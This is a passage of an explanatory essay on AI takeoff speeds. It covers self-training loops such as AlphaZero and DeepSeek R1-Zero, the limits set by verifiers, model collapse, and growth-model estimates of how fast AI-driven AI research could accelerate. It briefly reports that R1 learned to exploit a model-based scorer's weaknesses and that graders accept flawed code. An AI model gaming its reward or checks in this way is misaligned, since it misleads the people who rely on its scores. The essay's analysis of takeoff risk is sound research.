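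Doubling the rate of progress is also far from enough to fit ten years of progress at the old rate into six months, which would require a twentyfold speedup. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would take about 22 months to grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, or roughly a full working year.

Deciding when a takeoff begins is harder. AI is now far better than almost everyone at proving theorems, but METR's staff could not use any of the evaluations that AI designed. If AI reaches human level at AI research only when it also has the judgment to design usable evaluations, the takeoff has not begun, and the years since GPT-3 are little help in predicting how long it will last. Cotra thinks the recent acceleration could compound, and that extrapolating it would lead to superintelligence within a year. A takeoff of that length would be at the slow end of rapid or slightly too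 slow to count, and it depends on whether each improvement in AI keeps producing a large enough improvement in research.

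## How far can a system improve by training on its own answers?

The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 came from the mildest useful form of bootstrapping, a loop in which people set the training method and the model trains on its own checked answers. If this loop could produce a strong oracle, developers would not need to let AI do AI research.

### One round of the loop

In each round, the model makes many varied attempts at each problem, and a verifier marks them. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and usually makes the failed ones less likely. The updated model makes the attempts for the next round.

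Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. The model therefore gets a correct solution to learn from on nearly three-quarters of the problems, although a user who asked only once would almost always get a wrong answer. If the success rate is zero, no number of attempts will produce a correct solution to learn from.

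The same limit appears in the arithmetic of GRPO, the training method that DeepSeek used. It scores each attempt 1 or 0 and then calculates an "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from that attempt:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If only one attempt in a group of 16 is right, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong attempt gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. A group of 16 correct attempts also has no effect, so the training works only on problems that the model sometimes solves.

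But the set of such problems can grow. If a model gets each step of a solution right 70% of the time, it completes ten steps in a row about 3% of the time and thirty steps about once in 44,000 attempts. Training on the ten-step problems might raise its reliability to 95% per step. It would then complete thirty steps in about 21% of attempts, so thirty-step problems, which it almost never solved before, would become good training material. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains many of the apparently new abilities of reasoning models this way.

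### AlphaZero

The best historical example is AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind introduced in December 2017. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability *p* for each move, and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly. This search gives a better set of move probabilities, *π*. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with an actual result *z*. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce

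(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*,

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term improves the network's prediction of who will win. The second distils the results of the search into the network, as in AlphaGo Zero. The next search starts from better suggestions and so finds better moves again.

AlphaZero started with random weights and overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, after four hours of training. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games. It was this short because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games, which would have taken one chip more than five years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the finished program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

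Training changed only the weights of AlphaZero's network. People wrote the search, the network design and the training rule, and AlphaZero never altered them. Its chess rating rose steeply and then flattened, with little gain in the five hours after it passed Stockfish. Frequent draws compress ratings in top-level chess, which exaggerates the flattening. A larger network or a longer run might have improved it further, but people would have had to provide those.

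A system that trains on its own output can become superhuman without improving explosively. AlphaZero leveled off, but only after it had passed every human player. Yudkowsky had expected a process that feeds on itself either to fizzle out or to explode.

In his emails with Tallinn in May 2011, Karnofsky accepted that a program could in theory learn superhuman chess by trial and error, because people fully understand the rules. He added, accurately at the time, that the real history of chess programs was much closer to people writing the right algorithm themselves, and that the same was true of most useful superhuman software. Six years later, AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone, almost exactly the method he had accepted as possible in theory.

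Karnofsky's view is still partly right. People still wrote an algorithm, but it was for learning chess and contained no advice on how to play. The strongest chess programs of 2026 combine the two approaches. Stockfish, which is ahead again, uses a search that people have refined for years and a neural network that evaluates positions. The network learned partly from games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, played against itself.

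The method worked for three games, but the skill did not carry over from one to another. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### The loop in a language model

DeepSeek's R1-Zero applied the same idea to written reasoning, as Guo, Yang and colleagues describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which came to about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The verifiers checked only final answers and whether code passed its tests, not the reasoning. Guo and colleagues report a final AIME score of 77.9%, above the 71% that DeepSeek had reported in January 2025.

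The model's answers grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had asked for longer ones. It began to check its work and to try other approaches when one failed. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when it went back over a step.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, wrote text that was hard to read, and did poorly at general writing. A verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't penalize any of these problems. DeepSeek added human-style examples and other kinds of training to produce R1, the version it released for general use.

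### Does the loop add abilities or only draw them out?

R1-Zero may have improved because training taught it to solve problems it could not solve before, or because training made it reliably give answers it could already produce occasionally. If the second explanation is right, pretraining limits how far a model can improve by training on its own answers.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the base models they came from. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than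 its trained version did.

In one training run by Yue and colleagues, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts steadily fell. Training had concentrated probability on a few approaches, and rarer ones that would have solved other problems dropped out. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the base model and were limited by it. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve, but this method requires a stronger model to exist already.

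One objection is that the base models were guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so bad reasoning will sometimes lead to the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also proved that rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more common, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

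Guessing can't be the whole explanation, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful solutions to 25 very hard problems from one test and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess hardly ever passes a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues also relied on another language model to judge the reasoning, with spot checks by people.

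Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave a more persuasive reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026). They argued that the usual training recipe spends most of its effort on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem cannot add to what the model is able to solve, but it can make the model lose alternative approaches. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, first-attempt success on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

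The same researchers found that during training the model learned to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, success within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on such problems can help if it penalises failures outright, because the penalty pushes the model away from whatever it has tried. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured is partly caused by the training method.

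Cai and colleagues widened the range more, by an average of 9.8 percentage points at 256 attempts, while ordinary reinforcement learning narrowed it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked solutions to only about 20 problems at the edge of its ability before returning to reinforcement learning. The solutions came from a teacher, so the model was no longer learning only from its own answers.

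Small, controlled experiments give a better idea of what the loop can create. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to do arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation. Some copies learned to work forwards from the start, some backwards from the result, and some both ways. Reinforcement learning on harder problems left the forward-only copies at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%. The copies with both methods learned which one suited each problem and exceeded 95%. None of the single-method copies discovered the other method. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result. Training raised accuracy on one geometry skill from 13% to more than 80%, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different strategy.

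However, models can learn to combine familiar skills in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved larger puzzles than any they had trained on and used arrangements of operations they had not practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%.

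Studies of the models' internals also reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were absent early in training and appeared later. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concluded that training changes what a model outputs but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. The two results concern different features, so both could be correct.

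Much of the dispute depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so saying that the base model could already solve a problem means little without saying how many attempts it needed. An oracle's users usually need it to succeed on the first attempt. A health ministry that received 256 malaria plans, one of them excellent, would have no quick way to find that one. If training makes the excellent plan come first, the ministry benefits even if the base model could have produced the same plan.

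The loop has to do more than that to answer questions that nobody has answered. The evidence suggests that it can reach new solutions by making each step more reliable and combining known methods, but that it seldom invents a method from nothing. That may be less of a restriction than it sounds, because much original research combines known methods. Most of these experiments also used models with no more than 32 billion weights and fairly short training. The systems that proved new theorems in 2026 came from far larger efforts, and nobody has published a comparison of those systems with their base models.

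### When the model sets its own problems

The loop also needs a supply of problems at the right difficulty. In Absolute Zero, a method that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, one model writes the problems and solves them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. The model tries to work out the hidden part, and a computer checks the answer by running the program.

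The model earns one reward for solving a problem and another for setting a good one. If it solves a problem in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the reward for setting that problem is 1 − *s*, or zero if every attempt fails. The setting reward is therefore highest for problems that are very hard but still possible. A model with seven billion weights, trained this way without any problems written by people, gained about 10 percentage points on average across tests of coding and mathematics.

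This removes one job people had been doing. People still chose the type of problem, the programming language and both reward rules. The model could also practise only what a program can express.

### Questions that nobody can check directly

In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a version of the loop for questions with no verifier. Like AlphaZero, it alternates between a slow process and a fast network, but the slow process is a person working with several copies of the model instead of a search.

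Suppose the health ministry asks how to reduce malaria in a region. In the amplification step, a person breaks the question into ten smaller ones, such as which mosquitoes live there and whether they resist the usual insecticides. Copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. In the distillation step, developers train the model to give the combined answer immediately. In the next round, the person can delegate harder questions, because the model can now answer each one about as well as the person and the copies did together before.

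If a person spends an hour on each question and each round multiplies the work behind an answer by ten, by the seventh round a quick answer would represent a million hours of human thought, or about 500 working years. That would satisfy the demanding reading of what an oracle should do. People would have to choose how to divide questions and combine answers, but the AI wouldn't have to do any AI research.

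But errors multiply too. Suppose an answer is right only if all ten of the answers beneath it are right, and the simplest answers are 99% reliable. Reliability falls to about 90% one level up, 37% at the next level, and close to zero at the one after that. The method therefore needs some way to catch mistakes at every level, such as asking the same question in several ways. Some questions may not be able to be divided into simpler ones at all, if the useful insight comes only to someone who has the whole problem in mind.

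Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models learned to solve them without being shown the correct answers. But those tasks divide neatly into parts, so the result is weak evidence about how the method would do on a question like malaria policy.

### What stops the loop

For many subjects, the obstacle is the lack of a reliable verifier. Guo and colleagues could not find a dependable way to score writing automatically, so they used a second model as the scorer, as OpenAI had for GPT-4. They used it only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because with more steps R1 learned to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. They did not use such scorers at all for reasoning problems.

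A verifier that makes a few mistakes does the most harm on the hardest problems. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right in 2% of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 200 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so about a third of the new training data is wrong. If the model is right only once in 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts that one answer along with about 100 wrong ones. Training on this data makes the mistakes that the verifier misses more common in the next round, so the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

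Ordinary software tests already have this flaw. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test of fixing real software. It is far harder to get a wrong answer past a proof checker, which helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what people wanted proved.

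Training on its own answers can also make a system's output less varied. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on text, then trained several generations of models, each on the previous one's output. The later models produced repetitive nonsense. Rare material disappears first. If something makes up one in a thousand of a model's outputs and the next model learns from 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in them, and later generations cannot recover it once it is gone. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse, and some commentators took it as proof that AI cannot learn from AI.

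That conclusion was too strong. In the same study, keeping even 10% of the original data greatly reduced the damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that the outcome depends on whether each generation's data replaces the old data or adds to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its first-generation value if the data accumulates.

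Neither result describes the verifier loop very well, because the models in them learned from whatever their predecessors wrote, right or wrong. A verifier adds information the model did not have about which of its answers are correct. The loss of variety that Yue and colleagues measured is a more relevant warning. It makes the loop level off early, but developers can reduce it by training less on problems the model already solves.

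### Which subjects an oracle could master

The loop works best where checks are fast, take few resources and are hard to game. Examples include board games, formal mathematics, well-specified programming and many engineering problems that a computer can simulate accurately. In these subjects, an oracle could plausibly far surpass people while people kept control of the method.

Other subjects have a good but slow verifier. A laboratory can test whether a drug binds to its target, but each round may take weeks and cost a lot. A forecast about next year's malaria cases takes a year to check. Old records help, since a hospital can ask a model to predict what happened to past patients, but the records cover only the treatments doctors chose. For ethics, long-range policy and much of strategy, there may never be an agreed answer to check against.

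Reed argues that models don't have the material to practice most valuable work. The internet contains a vast amount of actual code, but for most jobs it has only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He admits to making bombastic claims, and he probably underrates pretraining, which had already made GPT-4 good at diagnosing written cases without any practice on patients. But R1's results give his main point some support. The stage of training that focused on reasoning improved the model markedly at mathematics and coding, but only marginally on general tasks. Practice at reasoning also can't teach a model facts it has never seen. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1-Zero scored 30.3% and the finished R1 scored 30.1%.

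A system that trains on its own answers need not cause a general takeoff. It can improve very rapidly in one subject, as AlphaZero showed, but the improvement depends on having a way to check answers in that subject, and it tends to level off. The next subject requires another way to check answers, which people have to build or which relies on real-world experiments that take time. Skill in most subjects also doesn't improve the training process.

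Programming is the exception, because it is one of the easiest subjects to check and also a large part of AI research. Some other parts of AI research can be checked too, such as whether a change makes a model train faster. A developer who used the loop only to build an oracle for mathematics and software would therefore also have trained a system capable of helping to improve the loop.

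## When does AI help with AI research lead to a rapid takeoff?

Suppose a system trained on programming became as good at AI research as the people who do it now. Every improvement it found would make it better at finding the next one, or let its owners run more copies of it. I. J. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". But ideas get harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion may not follow if this happens quickly enough, or if research runs short of something that AI can't supply.

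### The growth model

Most attempts to work out which effect wins use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for economic growth in general. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it. If *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI of a given ability. Let *R* be the amount of research effort. Then

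growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β),

where *c* is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. If it is 0.6, doubling them makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of *S* takes 41% longer than the one before.

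AI companies have so far avoided that slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips. Progress stays steady if *R*^λ grows exactly as fast as *S*^β, and in that case

growth rate of *S* ÷ growth rate of *R* = λ/β.

This ratio is *r*, the returns to research. It gives the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Now let AI do the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling *S* doubles the number of AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *S*, and the equation becomes

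growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as *S* rises if λ is larger than β (that is, if *r* is above 1) and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Take β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, so that *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, and the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the whole series takes

1 + 0.933 + 0.871 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 15 units.

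In theory, software becomes infinitely efficient after 15 times the first doubling time. Real software has limits, so the doublings would stop before then, but each one would take less time than the one before.

With λ = 0.4, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so the tenth takes nearly twice as long as the first. AI still helps to improve AI, and the software keeps getting better, but more and more slowly.

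### Why *r* doesn't settle the speed

The difference between those two cases is small at first. The first ten doublings together take 7.5 times as long as the first one when *r* is 1.2, and 14 times as long when *r* is 0.8. Whether a takeoff is rapid also depends on how long the first doubling takes, which depends on how much research effort jumps when AI takes over the research.

Suppose software efficiency was tripling every year at that moment, a common estimate of the recent rate. The table shows how long ten more doublings would take with β = 0.5 and no new chips.

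| Research effort when AI takes over | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 4.7 years | 8.8 years |
| 10 times | 14 months | 3.5 years |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 17 months |
| 1,000 times | 27 days | 6.7 months |

A fading loop can therefore still be rapid if it starts with a big enough jump, and an explosive one can take years if it starts slowly. Ten doublings is a thousandfold gain, about what Genewein and colleagues expected from three years of progress in chips, spending and algorithms at the past decade's combined rate. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to get from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level.

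In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, tried to allow for all of this. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A threefold speed-up would be dramatic, but not a takeoff within days or months.

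The bottom row of the table is the least realistic. According to the equation, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, but even an unlimited number couldn't finish in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagreed about how strong the loop would be and where it would run. Yudkowsky thought that earlier progress had looked steady because the human brain, which did the research, stayed the same. He expected this steadiness to end once research improved the researcher, and he thought a single project could leave everyone else behind.

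Hanson replied that useful innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, which firms find separately and copy from one another, so a project that relied on its own discoveries would miss most of the world's. He still expected growth to speed up. Farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow far faster, and he thought AI might shorten its doubling time from about fifteen years to weeks or months, but he expected many firms to advance together.

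The growth model gives a rough idea of how much Hanson's point matters. If half of a company's useful ideas come from outside, making its own researchers ten times as productive raises its total research effort only 5.5 times. Ideas travel quickly between AI companies. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from the AI research institute Epoch AI, mentions that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. This quick spread of ideas is better evidence against one project pulling far ahead than against a rapid takeoff of the whole industry.

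Most estimates of *r* are fairly close to 1, where the loop neither fades nor accelerates very quickly. This seems to weaken Yudkowsky's argument that a self-improving process should either fizzle or explode.

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for continuous progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone has an AI that is excellent at research, someone will have one that is slightly worse, and people will already be using it because it is valuable. The speed-up should therefore arrive in stages. He made the testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

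One objection is that a modest difference between chimpanzee and human brains produced an enormous difference in abilities. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to invent technology, whereas AI developers do select for useful abilities and so are less likely to leave one undeveloped until it suddenly appears. The fairly smooth growth of METR's time horizon since 2019 fits his view.

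Continuous progress can still become fast, and Christiano did not expect it to stay slow. In the example with *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, so progress never jumps, but it still ends in an explosion. For someone who wants an oracle, the main benefit of continuity is that developers would pass through many intermediate systems and could stop at one of them.

### Estimates of *r*

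Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort, using data from years when people did the research. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at 0.83 for chess programs. The following year, Daniel Eth and Davidson compared several fields of AI and estimated a range of 1 to 4, while Davidson and Houlden used data on computer vision and got a central estimate of 1.2.

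*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives new estimates, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the growth of staff at AI companies instead. It also focuses on the efficiency of running AI rather than training it, because that determines how many AI researchers a company's chips can run.

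| Study | Subject | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of AI | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

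All but two of the ranges include values both above and below 1, and the estimates depend heavily on what counts as research effort. A count of papers about language models misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip past a layer and come from work on computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending and staff. They took annual growth rates of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency, all in natural logarithms, so that 1.1 means roughly tripling. They also assumed that compute accounted for about two-thirds of research spending. The result is

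*r* = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96,

about half their estimate from papers. But this method ignores outside research, which OpenAI also uses. If research effort across the whole field grew more slowly than at OpenAI, the true *r* is higher.

The growth of software efficiency is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to 10-fold a year, for all improvements together. If research effort tripled every year, the lower estimate would imply an *r* of about 0.4, which would make the loop fade quickly, and the higher one would imply an *r* of about 2.1, which would make it explode.

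Even if better data on the past improved our estimates of λ and β, those estimates might not hold during an intelligence explosion. Jones designed his equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion would raise research effort by a factor of thousands.

### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

So far the calculation has measured research effort by the number of researchers. But researchers also need chips for experiments, and a company that suddenly has a million AI researchers does not have a million times as many chips.

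How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Researchers can partly make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If σ is above 1, they can keep doing this as their numbers grow. If it is below 1, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling. A standard formula, with experimental compute *K* and research labour *L* equally important at the start, is

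research effort = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

With compute held fixed, the formula gives these increases in research effort:

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | no limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson set out the objection that limited compute would hold back software progress, using an elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute of σ = 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

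If research effort can rise at most 30-fold, software progress can't keep accelerating forever, but it can still be rapid for a while. If software efficiency had been tripling every year before the increase, the first doubling at the ceiling would take about eight days. With effort held there and β = 0.5, each later doubling would take 41% longer than the one before, so the first five would take about three months and the next five about sixteen months. If σ were 0.5, effort could only double, which would be too little for a rapid takeoff.

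In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out when the loop explodes with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the condition is still *r* > 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill note that if compute's share is two-thirds, which divides *r* by three, all their estimates fall below 1. If σ is below 1, the loop explodes only if ideas get easier to find over time. Human researchers could then cause an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

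They also tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, the companies should have used far more compute per researcher, and they did. This gave an estimate of 2.58, well within the range where a shortage of compute wouldn't stop the loop.

But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models the company is trying to improve. Those models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for model size, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

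Neither estimate is reliable. Both come from 27 data points, and the researchers had no direct figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption is a especially serious problem for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. If the true ratio changed over time, the result could be badly wrong.

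There is a good historical argument against a very low σ. Since the early 2010s, experimental compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than the number of researchers. If neither could replace the other, one of them should have become almost worthless by now, yet companies still pay heavily for both. The argument is much weaker if the number of near-frontier experiments is what matters, since that number has probably changed far less.

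A thought experiment also suggests that extra thinking would speed up AI research. A company with OpenAI's chips but researchers who think ten times as slowly would surely make slower progress than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping at exactly the speed of human brains. But the slow researchers would have more compute than they could use, while real researchers constantly ask for more. So the gain from making real researchers ten times as fast is probably smaller than the loss from making them ten times as slow.

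Another reply is that better software also lets the company run more experiments on the same chips. If *S* doubles, it can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, so both inputs to research grow and the condition returns to *r* > 1. But this works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same kind. If the company uses its better software to train stronger models, experiments at the frontier become more demanding too, and the number it can run doesn't change.

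The dispute depends largely on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that improvements in pretraining had helped large models more than small ones, which is a reason to doubt that small experiments are a good guide. But researchers may have found such improvements because they were working on ever larger models, and might have found others if compute had been fixed. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

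### Data and the parts AI can't improve

AI software gets better partly because developers find better data. Beren Millidge (2025) argues that this accounts for most of what researchers count as algorithmic progress. Filtering bad text out of a training set can help a great deal, but most of that gain can't be repeated. Developers also spend heavily on examples and practice problems for later stages of training. If Millidge is right, AI researchers would need a supply of new data, as well as better algorithms, to speed up progress.

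AI can generate much of the training data it needs for mathematics and programming, but it can't generate the results of a malaria trial. A 2024 study of language models by Ho and others supports a more optimistic view, finding that most improvements in algorithms had helped models learn more from the same amount of data.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only the narrow abilities, so progress in coding, algorithms and mathematics could accelerate sharply while an oracle's answers about public health improved no faster than before. The acceleration could eventually spread to other fields, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

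The loop can also stall if AI improves only part of the software. Suppose training a model splits its compute equally between two processes. If AI made one of them a thousand times as efficient, training would still need just over half as much compute as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then stop until somebody improved the other process. A company that saw the first few improvements arrive quickly could easily mistake them for the start of a rapid takeoff.

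### The models of 2026

The simplest growth model treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates AI's efficiency (how much research a chip produces on tasks AI can already do) from its capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all).

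Efficiency and capability each have their own version of *r*, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. If efficiency improves much faster than capability, the work that only people can do slows down everything else. If capability improves much faster, a company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimated capability from the growth of METR's time horizon and the lengths of METR's tasks. He attributed 46% of the growth to software and the rest to computing power. This gave returns of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, meaning each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. He then tried 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the combinations, and the return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%.

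Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which probably makes an explosion look too likely. It also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could have the opposite effect. The most useful result is that the biggest uncertainty is how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance, which AI companies could measure.

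Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how much a better AI speeds up research today. They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they take *r* to be about 1. Past models suggest that making software 1% more efficient raises capability by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by about

1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%.

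When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI tools gave experienced programmers little or no advantage. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain was about 9% per point, compounded, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not yet sustaining itself but was getting stronger.

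An average over the whole period could hide a recent change. If all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it was 19% per point, which is above the threshold. But staff probably overestimated the gain, and it covers only their own work, not the compute that research also needs. If labour and compute matter equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, or 9% per point over those eight points. The loop was therefore probably still below the threshold in spring 2026, though the margin is uncertain.

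### What this means for an oracle

An oracle's developers might avoid a rapid takeoff simply because *r* turns out to be below 1. It would be unwise to rely on this, because estimates that ignore compute bottlenecks are mostly near or above 1, while those that allow for them are mostly below. A low *r* would also give little protection if AI raised research effort a thousandfold when it took over the research.

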